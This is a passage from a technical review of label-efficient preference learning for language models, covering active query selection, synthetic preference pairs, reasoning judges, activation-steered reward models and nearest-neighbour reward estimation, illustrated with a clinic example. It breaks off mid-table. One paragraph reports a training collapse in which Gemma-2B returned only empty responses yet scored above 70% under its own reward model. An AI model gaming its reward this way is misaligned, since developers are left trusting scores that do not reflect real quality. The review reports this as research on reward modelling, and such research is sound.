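Researchers disagree about which questions are the most useful. Liu and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, in their system, SEA. It keeps several reward estimates, picks one at random, and uses the response with the highest score under that estimate as the first of a pair. When the judges are paid, the second response is the one whose predicted result against the first varies most across the estimates. When there are few labels, different estimates score different responses highest, so the judges see a wide range of responses. As labels accumulate, the highest-scoring responses converge on good ones.

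They compared this rule with one that always picks the most uncertain pair, which is close to Asghari and colleagues' method. Thompson sampling produced the better final model. A doctor's choice seems to be more useful when at least one of the two replies might be the best.

A simpler approach is to request labels for near-ties, which are pairs of replies with a small difference in reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends these pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, apply a similar idea to DPO and call the result ADPO. ADPO uses the language model's own DPO reward to predict which reply a person would choose. If the two predicted scores differ by less than a threshold, the developers request a label. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction, called a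 pseudo-label. One formula in the paper has the rule reversed, but the text and the reported label counts fit this version. The weakness of choosing near-ties is that developers may request labels that don't help. In the rash example, replies A and B would qualify, although no number of labels would show that either is better.

Ji and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the number of labels needed has an upper limit that does not grow with the number of questions. Apart from logarithmic factors, this limit is proportional to *d*²/Δ², where *d* is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a best response and a worse one. The proof does not apply to ADPO itself.

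*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes the opposite rule of asking about the pairs with the *largest* predicted gap. Some of those predictions are confidently wrong, and the model learns a lot from them under DPO. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the predicted gap is about twenty times as large for a pair the model gets wrong by three points as for a pair it gets right by three points. The paper's analysis confirms that the rule selected many confident errors.

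But it can only do so while the model makes them. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *ActiveDPO* that as the predictions improve, the model already ranks more of the pairs with the largest gaps correctly. Labels on those pairs are then almost wasted. At the clinic, the doctors would spend their later sessions confirming that a helpful reply is better than one about the wrong disease.

Lin and colleagues look for pairs unlike those already labelled, as do Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, whose method is called APO. Both describe a pair by a list of numbers, *z*, that captures how its two responses differ. For Das and colleagues these numbers come from the model's internal representation of the text. Lin and colleagues derive them from the changes to the weights that training on each response would cause, compressed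 to 8,192 numbers. The uncertainty about a pair is then

√(*z*ᵀ *V*⁻¹ *z*)

where the matrix *V* adds up the directions that earlier labels have covered. Suppose the list has only two numbers, *V* starts as the identity matrix, and all of the first 99 labelled pairs had *z* = (1, 0). Another pair of that kind has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair with *z* = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, so the second pair goes to the doctors. This rule can choose prompts as well as responses, which Asghari and colleagues leave to future work.

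Developers can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should help most. The clinic could get more from the same number of labels by sending its rash questions to a dermatologist, who would make fewer wrong choices.

### How much each method saved

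The table gives the source of the labels and the main result for each method. Almost all of the judges were trained models.

| Method | Source of the labels | Number of labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA (Liu and colleagues) | Reward model | A half to a fifth of the baseline's | Same win rates as online DPO on random pairs |
| ADPO (Ji and colleagues) | Existing preference data | 32,000 | Average test score of 59.0, against 58.7 for DPO with 62,000 |
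| APO, film reviews (Das and colleagues) | Sentiment classifier | 250 | More accurate reward model than with 2,000 random labels |
| APO, dialogues (Das and colleagues) | Reward model | 2,000 | 60% of contests won against random selection |
| ActiveDPO (Lin and colleagues) | Reward models | 50 per round | Higher average reward than random selection |

SEA has the clearest evidence that selection itself saves labels, because the method it was compared with was also online and used DPO. Liu and colleagues tested models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on summarizing Reddit posts, and SEA did better at every size. The judge's labels had no noise, so doctors would probably have to give more labels, though the ratio of labels needed by the two methods might stay the same.

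ADPO's saving looks weaker when compared with stopping ordinary DPO early. Ji and colleagues report that DPO scored 58.60 after 35,700 labels, almost the same as the 58.66 it reached with all 62,000. Stopping there would have saved over 40% of the labels with almost no loss in score. ADPO scored 0.4 points higher than this early version, but the whole lead came from one of the six tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, ADPO averaged 61.7 and the early version of DPO 62.0. All six tests measure knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, so they are an indirect measure of whether people would prefer the responses.

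The benefit seems to have come from training on the model's own confident predictions rather than from the choice of questions. When Ji and colleagues removed these pseudo-labels and trained only on the pairs selected for labelling, the average fell to between 58.4 and 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO did slightly better with fewer labels. Any method could add training on confident predictions without changing how it chooses questions.

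Of these experiments, APO's test on film reviews comes closest to the clinic's budget. Das and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a pool of 5,000 comparisons in which the more positive review always counted as the better one. The language model trained with 500 selected labels beat the one trained with 2,000 randomly chosen labels in 60% of contests. But positive sentiment is an unusually simple preference. A reward model might learn it from a few hundred well-spread examples and still be unable to learn what makes good medical advice from the same number.

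The dialogue test used Gemma-2B and a pool of 8,000 comparisons built to show why selection matters. Pairs with nearly equal scores made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of the data it was drawn from. A random sample from the pool contains many of these uninformative pairs, so the advantage over random selection is probably larger than it would be on ordinary data.

ActiveDPO requests labels in small rounds. In each round, Lin and colleagues sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and requested labels for 50 of them. The clinic could label enough pairs for twenty such rounds. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than three alternatives on models from three families, with 2 to 7 billion weights, for both summaries and long answers to questions. The reward model that labelled the pairs also graded the results, on only 100 prompts per task. They ran one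 alternative, APO, in its original form, without new responses from the improving model, so ActiveDPO's lead over APO includes the benefit of learning online.

Lin and colleagues also found that a set of labels can suit one model and not another. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two halves of a data set and trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. The second set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. If a clinic plans to replace its base model every year, labels selected for the old model may therefore be a poor choice for the new one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) aims to select data sets that are not tied to a particular training algorithm. It estimates each response's quality, updates the estimate as labels arrive and lets developers plug in different selection rules.

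### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared selection with random choice in online DPO, using the same number of labels and the same training for both. The selection rule followed the 2024 proposal, first picking the prompts to which the model's responses were least predictable and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The experiments trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, using 10,000 examples for each task and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

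Selecting pairs did not consistently raise win rates. On the harmlessness task with GPT-5 mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones. With Skywork, a strong reward model, as the judge, the two approaches had win rates within five points of each other on all three models tested.

Selecting pairs did make training safer in some cases where it was prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on labels from a weak reward model, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. Each average covers only three runs, and the random runs varied widely because some collapsed and others did not. In one collapse, Gemma-2B returned only empty responses, yet its win rate was above 70% according to the reward model it trained on.

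Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time matters when a reward model supplies labels for almost nothing. But the clinic pays doctors for labels, so three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it saved even a few of their judgements. The lack of improvement in win rate is a more serious objection.

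Oh and colleagues' explanation is that a well-pretrained model needs only small adjustments, so a random sample of its latest responses is already varied and informative enough. Earlier results partly support this. Liu and colleagues found that the largest-gap rule saved many labels with a 1-billion-weight model but almost none at 6.9 billion. Lin and colleagues found it worse than random selection on Llama-2, and they expect the differences between selection rules to shrink with larger models and noisier data. But SEA, which uses a different rule, kept its advantage at 6.9 billion weights. The negative results are therefore mainly evidence against asking about the largest predicted gaps. They don't weaken the case for online labels, because the random pairs in Oh and colleagues' experiments also came from the model as it improved.

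Average win rates can also miss a benefit of selection. Das and colleagues construct a case in which random prompts provably lead to a serious error that more labels of the same kind would not correct. In the clinic's terms, suppose replies differ in how much detail they give about home care and how strongly they urge the patient to seek help. The true reward weights these two features by 0.5α and 0.87α, where α is a positive number.

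For all ordinary questions, the better reply has one more unit of detail and the same urgency, so it leads by 0.5α. The clinic's archive also holds one question about chest pain, for which the better reply has half a unit less detail and 0.87 units more urgency. That reply also leads by 0.5α, because the extra urgency adds 0.75α and the missing detail subtracts 0.25α.

If the random sample misses the chest-pain question, the doctors' choices show only that detail is good. The fitted reward model therefore puts a weight of α on detail and none on urgency. It ranks the replies to every ordinary question correctly, but for chest pain it scores the worse reply higher by 0.5α. Das and colleagues choose α so that the doctors almost always pick the better reply, and show that this failure occurs with a probability of at least 1 − 2*T*/*N*, for *T* labels and *N* prompts. With 1,000 labels and an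 archive of 100,000 questions, the probability is at least 98%.

APO would pick the question, because its two replies differ in a way unlike anything the doctors have labelled. Das and colleagues prove that APO's worst error on any prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, so four times as many labels halve the bound. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance. If the model's internal representation did not encode urgency at all, the rule would not favour the chest-pain question.

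The theorem concerns the worst prompt, whereas Oh and colleagues measured averages. Both results can be true, because failing on one question in 100,000 barely lowers a model's win rate. For a clinic, though, the rare question may matter most. The clinic could get some of the same protection without an algorithm by asking a doctor to list the emergencies that patients seldom write about and setting aside 100 of its 1,000 labels for them.

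## Building a reward signal from a small set of labels

Suppose the clinic's doctors have given their 1,000 judgements and have no time for more. The clinic can no longer pick better questions, but it can still choose how to turn the judgements into a scorer. An ordinary reward model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, learns little from so few labels. To get more out of a small, fixed set before training the language model itself, researchers make extra training pairs from the existing ones, use a few examples to adjust a model's internal activity, or show the labels to a language model that acts as the judge.

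All these methods rely on what a language model has already learned, so their results are easy to misread. A model trained on medical textbooks can often tell a good reply from a poor one without any labels from doctors. Suppose it picks the better reply 70% of the time without the labels and 75% with them, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels manages 60%. The method beats ordinary training by 15 points, but the labels added only five. Measuring the labels' contribution requires a label-free control, in which the same model does the same task without them.

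### New pairs made from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. LENS, the method Tao, Du and Li (2025) present in *Limited Preference Data?*, makes new preference pairs from embeddings alone, so no model has to write new responses and nobody has to judge them. The main experiment started with 1,000 labelled pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, turned each response and its prompt into an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

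A small network called a variational autoencoder then learns to compress those numbers to 16 and expand them again. It represents each response as a cloud of nearby points, and its training pushes the clouds for preferred and rejected responses apart. LENS adds random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the most plausible variants and expands them back into full embeddings. It treats variants of a preferred response as better than variants of a rejected one. Finally, it trains a small reward model on both the original and synthetic pairs.

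The method assumes that if a doctor preferred one reply to another, small changes to either would not have reversed the choice. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the reward gap in a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus one term for the autoencoder's errors and another that grows with σ√*d*, where σ is the size of the noise and *d* is 16. Pairs with a wide gap therefore keep their order, but noise can reverse a near-tie.

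To test the reward models, Tao and colleagues had each one choose the best of 16 responses to new prompts, then graded the choices with Skywork's reward model. On Anthropic's data, the average grade rose from 1.43 with the original 1,000 labelled pairs to 2.20 when synthetic pairs made the training set eight times as large. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.78 to 1.48. With 100 labelled pairs, a fourfold expansion raised the grade from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 labelled pairs and no synthetic ones.

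The usual alternative is to have a language model write new responses and a second model label them. Tao and colleagues tried this with several labellers, and the results varied with the labeller's quality, because the synthetic data inherits the labeller's mistakes. An eightfold expansion of Anthropic's data raised the grade from 1.49 to 1.93 when the labeller was a reward model trained on over 100,000 samples, and to 1.77 when the language model judged its own responses. When the labels were based only on the probability the model assigned to each response, the grade fell to 1.32.

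LENS did better than all of these without a labeller. Its synthetic pairs add no judgements to those in the original 1,000, so they probably help by reducing overfitting in the small reward model. LENS is therefore good evidence that ordinary training leaves some of the information in labels unused, although its embeddings come from a model that Meta had already aligned.

The noise has to be the right size. In the fourfold expansion, a variance of 0.01 gave a grade of 1.96, while 0.001 gave 1.63 and 1.0 gave 1.51. Pushing the preferred and rejected clouds too far apart also made the results worse, probably because the synthetic pairs became too easy for the reward model to learn from. Sampling embeddings from a plain bell curve, without the autoencoder, lowered the grade to 0.94 at eightfold expansion, which was worse than adding no synthetic pairs. The clinic would have to hold back some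 of its labels to find settings that work.

### Generated reasoning about each pair

Another way to get more training data from a label is to use it to grade several judgements written by a model. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) first fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model then receives a labelled pair of responses without the label and writes several judgements, each with reasons and a choice. The human label shows which judgements chose correctly. Every correct judgement forms a training pair with every incorrect one, so two correct and three incorrect judgements turn one label into six pairs. A weighted form of DPO trains the model on these pairs, with more weight on those where the model was confident in both judgements. The result is a judge that reasons about two responses before choosing one.

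If all the judgements agree, however, they form no pairs. This is harmless when they are all right, but when they are all wrong, the doctor's correction has no effect in the cases where the clinic most needs it. GFRIEND varies the prompts and the randomness of the sampling, which should make unanimous errors rarer. Another weakness is that, with only two replies to choose from, poor reasoning still reaches the right answer by luck about half the time, and training then reinforces that reasoning.

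Zhao and colleagues found that, with 3,000 labelled pairs, GFRIEND's judge chose the better response in 80.4% of cases on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same pairs scored 61.2%, and Llama without the labels scored 65.0%. They also built a medical data set from iCliniq, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, with 3,000 pairs for training and 500 for testing. On this test, GFRIEND scored 83.0%, the Bradley-Terry model 68.0% and Llama without the labels 51.0%.

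The Bradley-Terry baseline looks too weak to be a fair comparison. It scored 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, worse than chance, which suggests faulty training or a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The lead over unaided Llama is therefore more informative. Unaided Llama was close to guessing on the medical pairs, so training on the labelled pairs added something. But the lead also includes whatever Llama learned from the reasoning examples. A stricter control would keep those examples and remove the labels.

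In a companion paper, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, use the labels less directly. They fine-tune the same model on the preferred answers, then have it write five reasoned answers to each question and rank them by entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. The score for an answer is

score = −(entropy at the final answer) + λ × (average of the *m* highest entropies)

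where *m* and λ are settings. An answer does well if the model hesitated at a few points along the way but finished confidently. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. If the five scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the pushes are +0.4, +0.1, 0, −0.2 and −0.3.

That formula doesn't include any human choices. The labels affect the result mainly through the initial fine-tuning, and after that, training rewards the model's own confidence. If the model is uncertain at first and then becomes confident in the wrong dose of a drug, GEM will make that answer more likely.

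With 3,000 pairs, GEM averaged 75.7% on three preference tests, compared with 64.4% for DPO and 68.6% for IPO, a method in which the model judges its own responses. With 500 pairs, GEM reached 63.0%. On medical answers, it agreed with the labels 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.5% for RLHF with PPO and 70.1% for DPO. Zhao and colleagues say those labels came from "experts or heuristic signals", so some of the agreement may be with a simple rule rather than an expert's judgment.

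In the GFRIEND paper, Llama without any labels averages 64.8% on the same three tests. If both papers tested Llama the same way, DPO gained nothing from 3,000 labels. GFRIEND averages 75.0%, almost the same as GEM, although GFRIEND checks every judgement against a label and GEM does not. Much of the improvement in both may therefore come from training the model to reason before it chooses. Repeating both experiments with randomly shuffled labels would show how much, because any improvement that remained could not have come from human preferences.

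### A reward model steered by a few examples

The clinic could also use its labels to influence how the judge processes a reply, without changing the judge's weights. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs at most 130 labelled examples for each group of tasks. The method works on a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one.

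The model reads each example as a question, such as whether a reply meets a given standard, along with the correct answer. The method records the output of every attention head at the end of the question and averages it over the examples. A trial-and-error search then finds the heads whose averages most help predict the labels. To score a new reply, the method gives the model the same question, replaces the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages, and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the score. Because the method combines the labels into one set of averages, the model cannot look up an individual judgement.

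The table shows results on RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images.

| Method | Labelled examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", no steering | 0 | 50.1% |
| Model asked which response is better | 0 | 72.0% |
| Same question, with examples in the prompt | 8 | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 130 | 73.6% |
| Activation reward model | 12 | 76.1% |
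| Activation reward model | 130 | 77.2% |

The labels add about five points over the best judge available without labels, which is the fairest control, and four of those points came from the first 12 examples. The gain is 27 points over the unsteered version of the same scoring method, but most of that comes from drawing out ability the model already had, since it could choose correctly 72.0% of the time when asked directly. If each of RewardBench's four categories counts as a group of tasks with its own labels, the totals would be 48 labels instead of 12, and up to 520 instead of 130.

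Labels can contribute much more when the model's own preferences are wrong. In one test, another model had lengthened the incorrect answers without correcting them. Qwen preferred the correct answer only 1.4% of the time when asked directly. With 80 labelled examples, the activation reward model preferred it 78.4% of the time. Unaided judgement couldn't have produced that result, but a judge that had only learned to prefer shorter answers would also have done well.

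The method struggles with standards that a few examples cannot define. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, it scored 57.1% with 130 examples, slightly below the 58.6% the model scored without labels. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* attributes the method's better results on safety questions to their narrower standard. At the clinic, the method might work for checking whether a reply says when to seek urgent care, but less well for judging overall quality. The clinic would also need a model whose internal activity it can change, which rules out most commercial services.

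### Annotations in the judge's prompt

A judge can also read what people wrote about similar responses. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares this with training a reward model, for AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf after reading private records. In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email listing households that need extra rations. One response gives the names, family sizes and registration numbers the worker asked for, while another adds medical details about the children.

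The data set has 1,350 such pairs, 1,150 of them for training, and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each annotation records which response the person preferred, whether each response leaked private information or left out something useful, and why. The training pairs have about 2,840 annotations, an average of 2.47 each. At that rate, the clinic's 1,000 labels would cover about 400 questions. Doctors would also need more time to write reasons than to make a simple choice.

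During training, the language model writes four new responses to each scenario. In one version of the reward, a judge reads the scenario, the two original responses, all their annotations and two of the new responses, then scores which new response is better on a scale from −2 to +2. The judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained, so it can't pass on a stronger model's knowledge. The other version fine-tunes a copy of the same model to predict the annotators' leak labels and preferences, and this copy then compares new responses without seeing any annotations. Both versions compare all six pairs of new responses in both orders and use the results in the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

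Tamber and colleagues call a response clean if it neither leaks private information nor omits something useful. The table gives the share of clean responses on the 200 test scenarios.

| Model | Before training | Reward model trained on annotations | Annotations in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

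Keeping the annotations in the prompt worked better for all three models, by 1.5, 9.7 and 6.5 points. When the test prompt also told the models to consider privacy, the leads were 9 to 11 points. With 200 scenarios, the 1.5-point lead could easily be due to chance, but the consistent lead across models and prompts is more convincing.

On test pairs from the original data, the trained reward model predicted people's preferences correctly 77 to 83% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Compared with the judge with annotations, it led to fewer leaks for two of the three models, but all three left out useful information more often, in 59 to 62% of responses rather than 49 to 52%.

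Tamber and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned model on the omission labels, which they considered too sparse, or on the written reasons. The judge with annotations saw both in its prompt, and part of its lead probably comes from this extra information. Hiding the omission labels and reasons from the judge would make the comparison fairer. The final grading may also favour the judge with annotations, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read human annotations of each test scenario when they graded the responses.

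A judge of this kind has little information to work from when nobody has annotated the scenario. The clinic could use it to train a language model on 400 annotated questions, but could not use it the same way to score replies to new patients, whose questions have no annotations. For those questions, the model has to rely on what training stored in its weights. There is some evidence that this learning transfers. On PrivacyLens, a test outside the training data, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, though the two Qwen models improved by only about two percentage points.

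### What the labels contributed

The table compares each method with ordinary training on the same labels and with the closest available label-free result. The figure for LENS is a grade, and the rest are percentages.

| Method | Human labels | Without labels | Ordinary training | Method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS (Tao and colleagues), Anthropic's data | 1,000 pairs | None | 1.43 | 2.20 |
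| GFRIEND (Zhao and colleagues), RewardBench | 3,000 pairs | 65.0 | 61.2 | 80.4 |
| GEM (Zhao and colleagues), three tests | 3,000 pairs | 64.8, from the GFRIEND paper | 64.4 | 75.7 |
| Activation reward model, RewardBench | Up to 130 per group | 72.0 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
| Judge with annotations (Tamber and colleagues), Nemotron | About 2,840 annotations | No gain | 26.1 | 32.6 |

Tamber and colleagues come closest to a proper control. When they used the untrained judge without annotations as the reward, the language model got worse. Something in the annotated prompt therefore made the difference, but besides the human annotations, that prompt contained two complete responses written by models with 120 to 397 billion weights. The responses alone could have helped the judge. A stricter control would keep them and remove only the annotations.

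They also tested CI-RL, an earlier method whose reward needs no human labels. It checks responses against lists of permitted and forbidden phrases that GPT-4 wrote. CI-RL raised the share of clean responses to 24.1% for Qwen3-4B, 25.7% for Qwen3-8B and 21.9% for Nemotron. For Qwen3-8B, that was higher than with the reward model trained on human annotations. CI-RL used different training scenarios, so the comparison is only approximate, but the result shows that a stronger model can provide much of the improvement without human labels.

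The value of labels also depends on how good the judge already is. Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled 60 responses themselves and measured how well four commercial models agreed with their labels about leaks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reading the annotations raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.33 to 0.58. GPT-5.5 scored 0.59 with or without them, although they helped it spot omissions.

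Before choosing a method, the clinic could run its own control. It could set aside 200 of its labelled pairs, have an unmodified model choose between the replies in each pair, and count how often the choices match the doctors'. If about 70% matched, the sampling error would be about six points either way, so the clinic could detect a fifteen-point contribution from the labels but not a five-point one.

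## Estimating reward from similar stored examples

The clinic could also score a new reply without training a scorer, by averaging the scores of the most similar stored replies. This is nearest-neighbour regression, a non-parametric method. ALEC uses it to choose between possible continuations of a reply, but the method is much older, and most of the evidence about it comes from video games and statistical theory.

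### The weighted average

Suppose the *k* stored texts nearest to a new text *x* have the scores *v*₁ to *v*ₖ. The estimated score is

estimate(*x*) = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

The weights *w* set how much each stored text counts. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (Blundell, Uria and colleagues, 2016) gives all *k* neighbours the same weight. Do and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) uses 1/(distance² + δ), where the small constant δ prevents division by zero.

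Suppose the three stored replies nearest to a new reply about a rash have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and scores of 2, 1 and −1. Equal weights give an estimate of 0.67, cosine weights 0.87 and inverse-distance weights 1.28. The cosine estimate stays close to the plain average because the three weights are similar, while inverse-distance weighting gives the nearest reply four times the weight of the farthest. Pritzel and colleagues avoided weights that decrease even faster with distance, because the estimate for a new case far from all stored examples would then depend almost entirely on one neighbour.

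The number of neighbours matters as much as the weights. With *k* = 1, the estimate repeats any error the doctor made on that one reply. Averaging more replies cancels some of these errors but includes replies less similar to the new one, which blurs real differences. With Vicuna-7B as the base model, Do and colleagues' win rate for harmlessness rose from 59% with one neighbour to 73% with five, then fell to 65% with fifteen. For helpfulness, the win rate was 43% with one neighbour and 44% with three, both worse than the base model, and about 54% with five or more. For summaries, a single neighbour did best, at 53%. The harmlessness win rate was only 62% with three neighbours and 66% with ten, so the peak at five is oddly sharp and may be partly due to chance.

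With positive weights, the estimate lies between the lowest and highest scores in the average. A reward model can give a strange reply a higher score than any doctor gave, an error of the kind that reinforcement learning exploits. An average of stored scores cannot do that, but it can still give the strange reply a high score taken from quite different examples. *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that nearest-neighbour methods with a hand-picked distance measure extrapolate too aggressively when they learn from a fixed set of data.

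### Episodic control

Episodic control, the use of stored episodes to make decisions, comes from research on the brain. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, Lengyel and Dayan (2007) asked why acting on the memory of a single event could be better than acting on statistics gathered from many. They simulated decision trees in which an agent makes a series of choices, each with partly random consequences, and receives a reward at the end. One agent built a statistical model of the tree and searched it for the best choice. The other, the episodic controller, remembered which sequence of choices had led to the highest reward and repeated it.

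After a little experience, the episodic controller did better than an agent that searched a statistical model with some error, and its lead lasted longer in trees with more branches. Lengyel and Dayan set the amount of search error by hand. The episodic controller hardly improved after that early stage, and its final performance was poor. An agent with the same statistical model but an error-free search performed as well as possible at every stage. Lengyel and Dayan call episodic control statistically inefficient. It led early because it avoided a difficult calculation, not because it learned more from each experience.

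Do and colleagues cite Lengyel and Dayan's work as an inspiration for ALEC, but it gives little reason to expect a memory to get more out of 1,000 labels than a small trained scorer, which takes little computation to fit. Lengyel and Dayan also point out that averaging many remembered episodes, weighted by closeness, amounts to building a statistical model. ALEC does this, so their results for recalling a single episode don't directly apply to it.

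Blundell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned episodic control into a program that plays video games. For each possible action, the program keeps a table of situations and the highest return it has ever obtained after taking the action there. The return is the total reward from that point on. When a game ends, the program works backwards through it and updates each entry with the return *R*:

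new entry = max(old entry, *R*)

The result of one game therefore fills in many entries. A doctor's score for a finished reply can likewise supply a value for each unfinished version of it, though in each case all the entries still depend on one label.

Keeping the maximum works for games where an action always has the same result. With noisy labels, it would tend to make the stored values too high. If three doctors scored the same reply 2, 5 and 3, for example, the table would store 5. ALEC instead raises or lowers stored values as new scores arrive.

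Blundell and colleagues' program initially learned faster than every parametric agent on all five Atari games they tried. Some parametric agents later overtook it on two games, Q\*bert and River Raid. Blundell and colleagues attribute this partly to those agents' ability to generalise beyond nearby cases. Atari also suits this kind of table because 10% to 60% of the situations the program met, depending on the game, exactly matched a stored one.

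The clinic will almost never see the same reply twice, so a closer comparison is a set of three tasks in a 3D maze, where fewer than 0.1% of situations matched exactly. In a task of collecting apples and avoiding lemons, a parametric agent called A3C took over 40 million steps to reach a score that episodic control reached in under 3 million frames. In a simpler task with only apples, A3C eventually overtook episodic control. In the third task, rewards were so rare that A3C never averaged more than zero, while episodic control learned to earn a positive reward after 20 to 30 million frames. Using more neighbours raised the final scores considerably in the mazes but in only one of the Atari games.

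Pritzel and colleagues compared their version, Neural Episodic Control, with earlier agents on 57 Atari games. Neural Episodic Control trains its embedding on the rewards, while Blundell and colleagues' version uses a fixed embedding. The table gives the median score across the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score. A million frames is about five hours of play.

| Frames | Neural Episodic Control | Blundell and colleagues' version | Best parametric agent |
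|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 million | 36.0% | 26.6% | 3.3% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% |

The parametric agents overtake sooner on the mean than on the median because they did extremely well on a few games. On the mean, three of them were already ahead at 20 million frames, and by 40 million even the original 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) led by 151% to 145%.

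Memory was not the only cause of the large early lead. The parametric agents needed all rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 for stable training, so they could not distinguish large rewards from small ones. The memory-based agents did not need clipping, and Pritzel and colleagues say this helped them in games such as Ms. Pac-Man. They also attribute part of these agents' speed to the way returns were calculated. All the rival agents date from 2016 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how memory-based agents compare with newer ones.

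Even the "early" results in the table also come after far more experience than the clinic has. Each action lasts four frames, so the first row reflects 250,000 decisions, most of which added or updated an entry in memory, while the clinic has 1,000 labels. *Episodic Memory Deep Q-Networks* (2018) concludes from the same line of work that table-based methods generalise poorly, and recommends combining them with parametric learning.

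### How fast the error shrinks

According to statistical theory, the number of labels a memory needs depends mainly on the effective dimension *D*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the texts vary. If the clinic's replies differed only in topic and urgency, *D* would be about 2, even if each embedding contained hundreds of numbers.

The dimension determines how far away the neighbours are. If 1,000 points are evenly spaced along a line, the gap between them is a thousandth of its length. In a square, the gap is about a thirtieth of a side, and in a ten-dimensional cube it is half a side. So with ten dimensions, even the closest of 1,000 stored replies isn't very similar to a new one.

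Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, gives a limit on the squared error. Without its constants and logarithms, it is

σ²/*k* + λ² × (*k*/*n*)^(2/*D*)

where *n* is the number of stored labels, σ² is the variance of the noise in them, and λ is the fastest rate at which the true reward changes with distance. The first term is the noise left after averaging *k* labels. The second is the blur from using texts some distance away. The table gives the total for *n* = 1,000, with σ and λ both set to 1.

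| Neighbours | Noise | Blur, *D* = 2 | Total, *D* = 2 | Blur, *D* = 10 | Total, *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

With two dimensions, 32 neighbours are best and the error is small. With ten, the best choice is about 12, and most of the error is blur that no choice of *k* can remove. If the labels had no noise, a single neighbour would be best in both cases. The reward model used by Do and colleagues always gives the same finished response the same score, but an unfinished response can still end well or badly, so its stored value is still noisy.

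When *k* is chosen well for each *n*, the typical error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(2+*D*)), where *D* is the full number of dimensions. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) credits this rate to a 2002 book by Györfi and colleagues. Kpotufe proved that the effective dimension can replace *D*, and that no method can achieve a better rate when the only assumption is that the reward changes smoothly.

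A linear model makes a much stronger assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of *p* features. If that is correct, ordinary least squares has a typical error of about σ√(*p*/*n*), a standard textbook result. Every label helps to estimate the same *p* weights, whichever question it came from, whereas a label in a memory helps only with texts near it.

| Method | Error shrinks as | Labels needed to halve the error | Starting from 1,000 |
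|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | *n*^(−1/2) | 4 times as many | 4,000 |
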